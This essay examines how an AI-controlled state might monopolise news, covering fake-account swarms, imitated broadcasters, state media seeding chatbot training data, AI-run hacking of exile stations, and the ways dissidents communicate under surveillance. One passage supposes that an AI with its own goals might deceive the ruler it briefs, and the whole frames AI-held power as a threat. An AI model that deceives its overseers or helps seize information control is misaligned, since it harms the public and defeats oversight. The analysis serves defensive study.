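AI makes it much easier to fake a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a common goal and adapt to how people respond. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text at the same time, which made them easier to detect. Members of a swarm could each write differently, join different communities and appear to reach the same opinion independently.

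Schroeder and colleagues are mostly warning that these harms could happen. In an older, human-run campaign, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI could reach more people at less cost, but it would not necessarily change their minds.

A false crowd can do harm without changing what anybody thinks about the government, because it can change what people think about one another. Suppose a man is angry about a rise in bread prices and reads 50 comments about it, 45 of which support the government. If he thinks real people wrote them, he concludes that he is almost alone and stays at home. If he knows that the state can write as many comments as it likes, he learns nothing from any of them, including the five that agree with him. Either way, he has lost a means of finding out whether others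 would join him. The Germans similarly made the V less useful as a sign of resistance by hanging it on public buildings.

Exposing a swarm of fake accounts may not defeat it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some of the people behind such campaigns may even welcome exposure, because users who learn that many accounts are fake start to doubt the rest.

The state could also use AI to create fake dissidents. In the North Korean example, someone who approached five people ran about a 10% risk that at least one would inform. If half of the dissidents online were AI systems run by the police, someone who contacted five dissidents would have a 97% chance of reaching at least one fake. People would soon learn to deal only with those they had met in person, as readers of the *Chronicle of Current Events* did, and their networks would grow much more slowly.

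### Speaking in the BBC's name

The people who forged issues of the Moscow newspaper *Ekspress khronika* in the late 1980s had to print convincing fakes and mail them. With AI, anyone can imitate a newsreader's voice and face as well as a newspaper's layout. Disinformation campaigns have already published false reports under the names of the BBC and other broadcasters. Schroeder and colleagues note that deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

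Listeners who hear jamming can tell that the government is hiding something. They may not notice a good imitation of a station, which can also turn the station's reputation against it. A false report in a trusted voice could call off a strike or send people to a square where the police are waiting. It could also announce something that soon proves untrue, so that listeners blame the real station. A deliberate fake could spread as fast as the false report of a student's death did in Prague in 1989.

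Fakes can do damage even when listeners know they exist. Suppose a station's real reports are right 95% of the time and fakes are right 20% of the time. If half the reports people hear in the station's name are fake, and they can't tell which, the reports they hear are right only 57.5% of the time.

Imitation works best when the real station cannot contradict it. Listeners who can hear both versions at the same time will notice that something is wrong, so a government would probably have to jam the original too. It would also have to broadcast the imitation every night, although writing the scripts would no longer be much of an obstacle. A single fake video is useful for less time, but a few hours may be enough around an election or a coup.

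### State text in other people's chatbots

A foreign chatbot could be an outside channel for anyone who can reach it, but it may have learned some of its answers from the government whose censorship the user is trying to evade. Language models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Where a government allows only one version of events, most of the text available to learn from repeats that version. Chatbots also search the web while answering, so state media can affect an answer even if developers kept it out of the training data.

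Most of the Russian-language web comes from inside Russia, where the law suppresses views that contradict the official ones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a language model built for European languages, points out that Russian text on the affected topics will therefore make the state's view look like a consensus. The model's developers responded by filtering Russian-language data by topic. This helps, but somebody has to decide which topics a government has distorted.

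Small languages are easier to fill with official text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and uses it to measure how much of the web text available for training AI came from such outlets. The share reached 17.8% for Uyghur, spoken mainly in China's Xinjiang region. Even in a major language, one government may publish more than another. Russia's English-language state media cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine.

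The share of a model's answers that repeat the official line can differ from the share of state media in its training data, because the model may have learned about the same event from English newspapers and its developers can correct some biases later. But Waight and colleagues concluded in a 2026 paper in *Nature* that state control of the media does influence language models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian control of information also reappears in models' guardrails, the limits that developers set on what a model will answer.

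Some propagandists already seem to be writing for machines. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and get few human visitors. Its main audience is probably the software that gathers text for AI companies. A government that used AI to maintain its information monopoly could also produce almost unlimited text of this kind. People abroad who never read its newspapers might then get its account of events from their own chatbots.

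### Breaking into the station

A government could attack a broadcaster's computers instead of blocking or imitating its broadcasts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks to see whether they can carry out a whole attack by themselves. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step test, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test report by the security company Irregular, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a success rate of 59% on complete attacks, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

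AI that can carry out hacking threatens broadcasters with office networks, especially small ones. Free North Korea Radio, with its staff of five, is unlikely to have a security team. An intruder could delete a programme, replace it with a fake or, worst of all, find the names of people inside the country who had sent in news. When each attempt needed skilled human hackers, a government had to choose its targets. If AI did most of the hacking, the government could repeatedly try to break into every exile station and human rights group it knew of.

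These results do not mean that AI could take any foreign station off the air. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Real software has proved harder. In Irregular's tests on real systems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none of the "Elite" ones. A shortwave transmitter can also play a recording without any connection to the newsroom, and an intruder cannot delete a broadcast that people have already heard.

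AI companies also try to stop their models from helping attackers, and OpenAI increased its testing of the safeguards for Astra. A hostile government might instead use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. AISI found in 2025 that such models were six to ten months behind the best ones at cyberattacks. It later found a smaller gap, though it did not assume that open-weight models would match the newest advances. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but a five-person station may not have the time or money to do so.

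### What could go wrong for the ruler

Most of the opinion change that AI produces in experiments does not last. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants five to ten months after their 2026 persuasion experiments and found that the average shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Changes in attitudes towards other people may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a chat with a bot representing the opposing political party made Americans feel warmer towards that party, but only about a fifth of the effect remained a week later.

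A ruler could repeat the message every day. The covert chatbot repeated its message over eight weeks with no sign that the effect was building up, but its remarks were rare and brief. Nobody has tested months of frequent, open persuasion on people who have no other source of news. The fading of persuasive effects might also help an outside channel less than it seems to, because the effect of a true report from abroad could fade too if people hear it only once.

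People may also come to distrust the official AI. Users of the covert chatbot rated it somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it, even though it seldom mentioned basic income. More forceful persuasion would presumably be more obvious. But suspicion does not always protect people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Widespread distrust could also suit a ruler, because someone who believes nothing has no more reason to trust a foreign station or a neighbour's leaflet than the official AI.

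The ruler needs accurate information too, and total surveillance could make it harder to get. East Germany's youth researchers got fairly frank answers partly because their questionnaires were anonymous. If people know that an AI system hears everything they say, they will praise the government. The system might then report that the country is content, when people offered that praise mostly out of fear. It could look for other signs of discontent, such as absences from work, but people can learn to disguise those as well.

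Earlier dictators could compare the army's reports with those of the secret police. If one AI system watches the citizens, writes the news and briefs the ruler, a single error could affect all three. Using several systems would be safer only if they did not share training data and flaws. If the AI has its own goals, it may deceive the ruler too. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* assumes that leaders would want truthful AI advisers and could get them, at least if researchers had worked out how to make AI do what people intend. But leaders would still have to recognise a truthful adviser, and the people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

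A misinformed ruler can stay in power for a long time, so citizens would not necessarily benefit from any of this. But the risk of being misinformed gives the people at the top a reason to want a source of news that their own system has not written. Even Soviet Communist Party members listened to Western radio about as much as everyone else.

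## What the eight cases depended on, and what would survive AI control

The eight channels differed greatly in how many people they reached and in what those people could do with the news.

| Case | Did it reach people? | Did they believe it? | Did it show them that others knew? | Did it help them act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC V campaign, 1941–42 | Widely, though nobody counted | Mostly, and a V took little trust | Yes, until the Germans adopted the V | Only in small ways |
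| BBC and the Italian resistance, 1943–45 | Widely, often in groups | Yes, by most accounts | Partly, where people listened together | Yes, especially armed partisans |
| Radio Free Europe in Hungary, 1956 | Very widely | Many did, some too readily | Yes, but it also spread false hope | Yes, perhaps in a hopeless fight |
| Radio Free Europe in Poland and Czechoslovakia, 1976–89 | Widely | Yes, including one false report | Yes, by reporting strikes and protests | Yes, alongside groups on the ground |
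| Soviet samizdat | Few regular readers | Yes | Yes, among friends and between groups | A little, through petitions and small protests |
| Radio Liberty | About a tenth of adults a week under jamming | Often, especially existing doubters | Among friends, seldom among strangers | Little until the end of Soviet rule |
| West German television | Almost everyone with a signal | Largely | Yes, neighbours shared aerials | No measurable effect on the spread of protest |
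| Media in North Korea | Unknown, probably many near the border | Often, about life in the South | Very little since the crackdown | Some people escaped, but no opposition is known |

The clearest successes were the BBC's work with Italian partisans and Radio Free Europe's with the Polish opposition. Both stations broadcast from beyond the rulers' reach and had a record of accuracy, and people could listen to them in secret. Listeners also had some sign that others were listening, such as a group around one radio or strikers in another town making the same demands. Both countries had people inside them who could gather news and act on it.

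The Italian partisans needed less shared knowledge than the Poles, who needed hundreds of thousands of people for a national strike. To succeed, both also needed help that no broadcaster could provide. Allied armies were advancing through Italy, and Poland's Communists gave up power only when Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Reach was a poor guide to results. West German television came closest to reaching everybody, but researchers found no evidence that it spread protest. The *Chronicle of Current Events* had perhaps a thousand regular readers and still helped to connect persecuted groups across the Soviet Union.

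### One country, most of the world, or everywhere

An AI-held monopoly could remove some or all of these conditions, depending largely on how much of the world it covers. A monopoly in one country would have free neighbours, as East Germany did. A near-global monopoly would leave only a few free countries, perhaps far from most of the people who needed them. A global monopoly would leave no outside sender, so people would have only what they could tell one another or copy by hand. If rival AI systems divided the world, each might broadcast the others' failings, and listeners' situation would be closer to the near-global case.

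Any claim about these three versions is an inference from older cases and from what AI can do now.

### A sender that somebody has to pay for

A foreign station's own government can shut it down, even if the ruler it reports on cannot. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the dismantling of the US Agency for Global Media, which runs the Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) and Radio Free Asia. The agency put 1,042 employees on leave and stopped the Voice of America's broadcasts. In May, Radio Free Asia announced that it was laying off about 90% of its staff, as Michigan Public's *Radio Free Asia announces mass layoffs amid funding fight with Trump administration* (2025) reported.

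Courts have slowly reversed some of this. Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, compiled by campaigners for the station, covers the dispute and links to the court documents. In March 2026 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the government to undo the cuts. At a hearing six months later he was still asking its lawyers, "Why have you refused to tell me what happened to the agency?" The State Department's inspector general found that the agency had made most of its cuts in a single day and could not show that it had properly weighed the costs and benefits. On 5 October the Voice of America began updating its main English website again, after almost 19 months. It was then broadcasting in eight languages, none of them English, down from 49 before the cuts. On 10 November a federal appeals court ruled that Kari Lake, who had led the cuts, had acted unlawfully in trying to fire the station's director,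 Michael Abramowitz (Katz, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

RFE/RL, formed from the two Cold War stations, has survived but is smaller. In April 2025 the agency switched off the satellite feed of its Russian-language television channel, and viewers in Russia saw a blank screen with a message of regret (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US switches off satellite transmission of Radio Free Europe to Russia* (2025)). At the end of that year RFE/RL closed its Hungarian service, which had investigated and criticised Viktor Orbán's government (Koldomasov and Prysiazhniuk, 2026). In March 2026 it closed its services for Bulgaria, Romania, North Macedonia and Pakistan's tribal regions. RFE/RL (2026) said it would concentrate on Iran, Russia and the countries most exposed to Russian expansion, with $112.5 million from Congress for the year. It put its weekly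 audience in Russia at 10.1 million, or 8.7% of adults, but that figure comes from a 2023 survey.

In September 2026 RFE/RL's president, Stephen Capus, left, and the board chose Lisa Curtis to succeed him. According to RFE/RL, she had spent more than 20 years in the American government, including at the CIA. Hostile governments can easily use this background against a broadcaster that the CIA once funded in secret, even though it doesn't indicate how she will run the station.

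A court can order a government to reopen a station, but listeners will still have missed months of broadcasts. Having several sponsors would make a complete loss of broadcasts less likely. Suppose each sponsor's station has a 20% chance of being off the air when a crisis comes. With four independent sponsors, the chance that all four stations are off the air is 0.16%, or one in 625. In practice, sponsors are not fully independent. The United States and South Korea, the main sponsors of broadcasts to North Korea, both withdrew most of them within six months in 2025, though for different reasons.

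This risk would probably be worst under a near-global monopoly. The few remaining free countries would be the only possible sponsors, and they might value trade or peace with the AI-held bloc more than reaching listeners there. An AI ruler could offer to reduce tension if they stopped broadcasting, and South Korea gave up its own broadcasts partly in the hope of such a reduction.

A near-global monopoly would also have better places to put its jammers. If it held territory west of the listeners, it could jam broadcasts from there and avoid the evening weakness of Soviet jamming.

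### Shortwave during Iran's blackout

Recent communications shutdowns in Iran tested old radio equipment. On 8 January 2026, during the country's largest protests since the 1979 revolution, the authorities cut almost all internet access and telephone lines. Some access returned later that month. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the government cut off ordinary users again for about 88 days, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*.

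RFE/RL's Persian service, Radio Farda, returned to shortwave on 10 January, two days into the first blackout. *Radio Farda Returns to Shortwave* (2026), a post on a radio hobbyist's blog, lists its first schedule, from 9 am to 8.30 pm Tehran time. The station used four frequencies during the day but only one at a time, so a jammer following the schedule would have had only one to block. RFE/RL rented the transmitters from commercial companies. In a letter published by his office (2026), the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal cited a news report that Lake had refused to let Radio Farda use the American government's transmitters in Kuwait. The cuts had also taken the Voice of America's Persian service off the air. By the time of Blumenthal's next letter, *Amidst Ceasefire Negotiations, Blumenthal Calls on Trump Administration to Fully Restore VOA* (2026), that service was broadcasting around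 the clock again and the agency had promised transmitters to both services.

It is unclear how many Iranians heard any of this. RFE/RL's *Radio Farda Returns to Shortwave, Bypassing Iran’s Digital Blackout* gives Radio Farda a weekly audience of 6.5 million inside Iran, but that audience followed it on digital platforms, which the blackout had just cut off. Radio Farda's Instagram posts had 241.8 million views in the week up to 8 January, almost all from Iran. Shortwave could reach only part of that audience, since many of them presumably had no suitable radio or did not know the broadcast times or frequencies.

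Other exile broadcasters did the same. Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language station in Amsterdam, began a nightly programme at 11 pm Tehran time. Its director, Rieneke van Santen, said in Reuters Institute's *How to cover a country cut out from the Internet?* (2026) that the regime "cannot jam" shortwave. By March she said only that jamming it was "really difficult", according to Arab News' *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (2026). Her later statement is closer to the truth. Mauno Ritola, who manages a database of radio stations, describes in RFE/RL's *Random Numbers, Persian Code* a "bubble jammer" used against Radio Farda and the Persian broadcasts of the BBC and the Voice of America. In June Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group that had started its own Persian shortwave service in April, said that interference distorted its signal in some regions and blocked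 it completely in others (JURIST's *Iran accused of interfering with independent Farsi radio broadcasts*).

One recording suggests that the jamming has gaps. In July a hobbyist used a receiver in Qatar to record a Persian station transmitting from Britain. Shortwave Archive's *Radio 4DX* (2026) reports that the jammer was much weaker there than on similar receivers across Europe. This is probably because noise sent up from Iran passes over nearby Qatar and lands in Europe, much as Polish jammers would have missed Poland. If so, it would also pass over many Iranian towns, and the state would need local jammers to cover them. This is an inference from how shortwave works, and a single recording from outside Iran cannot confirm it.

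Shortwave can also carry messages that no AI could read. On the first day of the war, RFE/RL reports, a man's voice began reading out numbers in Persian. Such stations usually send coded instructions to agents who hold a matching list of random digits. The sender adds a digit from the list to each digit of the message and drops any ten, so a message digit of 4 and a secret digit of 9 become 3. Somebody without the list cannot recover the original digit, because any digit from 0 to 9 could have become that 3. If the list is truly random and nobody uses it twice, more computing power does not help. But the police could still find the list or jam the station, and somebody began jamming this one on 4 March. Hobbyists traced the signal to an area stretching from northern Italy to the Netherlands, although nobody has established who is sending it. If amateurs can trace a signal that far, an AI-held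 state with receivers in every town could probably find a secret transmitter on its own territory quickly, and under a global monopoly nobody could safely run one for long.

The blackout did the most damage to news coming out of Iran. Omid Rezaee, an Iranian journalist in Germany with contacts all over the country, told the Reuters Institute that he had "no access to any of them". In the first days he and other exiles had to rely on Iranian state media, as Radio Free Europe had under Polish martial law. They got a rough picture from limited satellite access and a few phone calls from people leaving the country, and other travellers carried out footage on their phones. Rezaee considered flying to Istanbul to question Iranians at the airport. Radio Farda could send news into Iran on 1950s technology, but it still needed sources there to supply the news.

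An AI-held state might not need a blackout. Cutting the internet is expensive and, like jamming, impossible to hide. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports that about a quarter of respondents to a survey after the war said they had lost a job or their main income because of the shutdown. If an AI system could read every message and quietly remove or alter the dangerous ones, the ruler could leave the network on, and fewer people would have an obvious reason to look for an old radio.

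### Knowing which station to trust, and hearing it

A record of accuracy takes years to build, but under a one-country monopoly people could rely on stations they already knew, as long as they could distinguish them from AI imitations. A clever imitator might report small, true scandals for months before lying about something important, so listeners would need a check that does not depend on what the station reports. A listener could ask a traveller to have the station read out a phrase she had chosen. Hearing it would show that her message had reached whoever was broadcasting. But this fails if the traveller works for the police, and it can reassure only the few people who know the phrase.

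Foreign stations would find it harder to stay accurate under a near-global monopoly, because fewer travellers would reach free countries and most of what the stations' staff could read from a distance would be official text. A careful station might have to say "we don't know" more often, as Radio Free Europe did in December 1981. Under a complete global monopoly, people would have to judge each report by the person who passed it on.

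Secret listening might survive better than accurate reporting. A shortwave radio does not send anyone a record of what it plays, and plenty of old sets still work. But a phone in the same room could recognise a foreign station by its sound, so people would need to use headphones or leave the phone elsewhere. An AI system could also search old sales records for everyone who had bought a suitable radio. Under a one-country monopoly, people could smuggle in new radios, but a near-global ruler would control most of the factories and could stop them from making radios that tune freely. Some people could still build a simple receiver from spare parts, as Italian anti-fascists did, but the audience would probably be small if people had to build their own.

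### Copying by hand when almost everything is watched

Copying by hand would matter most under a global monopoly. Suppose each person who copies a text makes *m* copies, a share *r* of recipients copy it again, and a share *s* of copies escape seizure. As with samizdat, the text keeps spreading only if *m* × *r* × *s* is above 1. If each person makes six copies and one recipient in four copies the text again, more than two-thirds of the copies must escape seizure.

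If AI surveillance cut this share to 20%, each round of copying would lead on average to only 6 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.3 more rounds. The text would die out after about nine copies, most of which would end up with the police. To keep it alive, five out of six recipients would have to copy it, even though copying would be far more dangerous than before.

People could instead write something shorter. A 40-word note takes only a minute or two to copy, so somebody might make 20 in an evening. If three recipients in ten did the same, the product would be 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2, enough for the note to spread. But if the police seize 80% of those 20 copies, and one seized copy in ten leads back to the person who wrote it, that person has an 81% chance of being caught. Few recipients would go on copying at those odds. Making more copies therefore cannot do much to offset near-total surveillance, and *s*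 itself has to stay high for the note to spread.

Paper would help because it sends no signal and somebody has to find it physically. Pencils and school notebooks are much harder to license than printing presses. Handwriting would be a weakness, since an AI system could compare a seized note with every form and school exercise it had on file. Block capitals might make the comparison harder. A typewriter would hide the handwriting but could itself be traced.

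Dealing only with people they knew personally would protect people from AI systems posing as dissidents, but not from a friend who informs. The state could also use years of messages and location records to identify their friends, and watch those friends first. The safest links might be old ones that left few records, such as a cousin in another village or someone from the same church.

The last requirement is places without sensors. Suppose 95% of copies survive when people hand them over in such a place, but only 10% survive anywhere else. For *s* to reach two-thirds, two-thirds of all handovers would have to happen in places without sensors. This might be possible in a farming district where people leave their phones at home, although an AI system might detect that the same five phones stayed at home every Sunday. It looks very unlikely in a city full of cameras.

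A national average would hide these differences. If 80% of copies survived in the farming district and 20% in the city, a text could circulate in the district for years while hardly anyone in the city saw it. Perhaps the most important unknown is how many places like the district would remain, which depends on how cheaply an AI-controlled state could install and maintain sensors everywhere.

If neighbouring countries were free, a text would not need to keep spreading at home. One copy would only have to reach a foreign radio station, as a single samizdat typescript could when it got to Munich. As an invented example, suppose somebody sends six copies towards the border by separate routes, each with four handovers. If 60% of handovers succeed, the chance that at least one copy gets out is about 57%, even though copying at that rate would die out inside the country. If only 20% succeed, the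 chance is about 1%. The example illustrates why an open border or a foreign radio station would make hand copying much more useful, but would not be enough to make it work under near-total surveillance.

### News of a grievance and proof that others share it

Foreign radio is best at supplying news. If soldiers shot strikers in a port and somebody got word out, a station in a free country could broadcast the news to everyone in range that evening. Smuggled recordings could add pictures, though AI has made pictures easier to fake. Hand-copied accounts could carry the same news under a global monopoly, but slowly. If each round of copying took two weeks, 20 rounds would take 40 weeks, which is far too slow for a call to join a strike but acceptable for a grievance that lasts for years, such as stolen land or missing relatives.

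Showing people that others share their grievance is harder, because most would listen alone and the state could fake public opinion. A foreign station could help by surveying travellers from the country, as Radio Liberty did, and announcing, for example, that a fifth of the population was listening. Listeners would have to trust the station's figure, and the station could run the surveys only if people still travelled abroad.

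A hand-copied page is some proof that somebody was willing to take a risk to make it. If each copier added a pencil stroke, a page with seven strokes would appear to have passed through seven such people. But the strokes would show only the length of one chain of copiers, not the number of chains, and the police could forge them as easily as the Germans drew Vs.

The best proof would probably come from things people can see for themselves and that are hard to fake, such as an empty factory floor or a crowd in a square. A radio station might ask people to switch off their lights at nine on a certain evening, and anyone at a window could see how many had. This would be clearer evidence than the hour the French spent indoors in 1941, because far fewer people sit in the dark at nine by chance. An AI system with access to the electricity meters could list everyone who took part, but the list would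 be less useful for choosing whom to arrest if half the city was on it. Under a global monopoly, a copied note could name the evening instead, provided people began passing it around months ahead. The ruler would probably see a copy too, and could hide how many people took part by cutting the power to the whole city just before nine.

Recent events in Iran suggest that a call from abroad can still get people to protest. In Maleki's survey, about a quarter of respondents said they had joined the January protests. Of these, 55% named a call by Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, as one of their reasons, while 71% named dissatisfaction with the Islamic Republic and 62% named prices and corruption. The survey reached people largely through tools for bypassing internet censorship, so it may overrepresent the government's opponents even after weighting. It also had no question about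 how people had heard the call. The protests peaked on 8 and 9 January, just as the internet blackout began, so the call had probably spread mainly before it. Radio Farda's shortwave broadcasts came too late to help spread the call.

### Would acting together still work?

The Iranian protesters could see one another in the streets, so they had common knowledge of their discontent. Government forces still killed large numbers of them, and the government stayed in power. Earlier opposition movements faced the same danger, but they had some leverage. Poland's government had to negotiate in 1980 partly because it could not run the shipyards without the strikers. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, guards had to decide whether to use force against people who could see their faces.

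A state under AI control might need neither workers nor guards, so even a general strike might do the ruler little harm. People under a one-country monopoly could still hope for sanctions, refuge or weapons from abroad. Under a near-global monopoly, they could expect much less outside help, and under a global one there would be none.

No state today is close to running without people, and a ruler who took power through AI would probably still depend for some time on miners, electricians and data-centre technicians. These workers could do far more with a warning from a foreign station, or a page from a friend, than the same number of people whose work the ruler no longer needed. They would also be the people the ruler had most reason to watch with AI.
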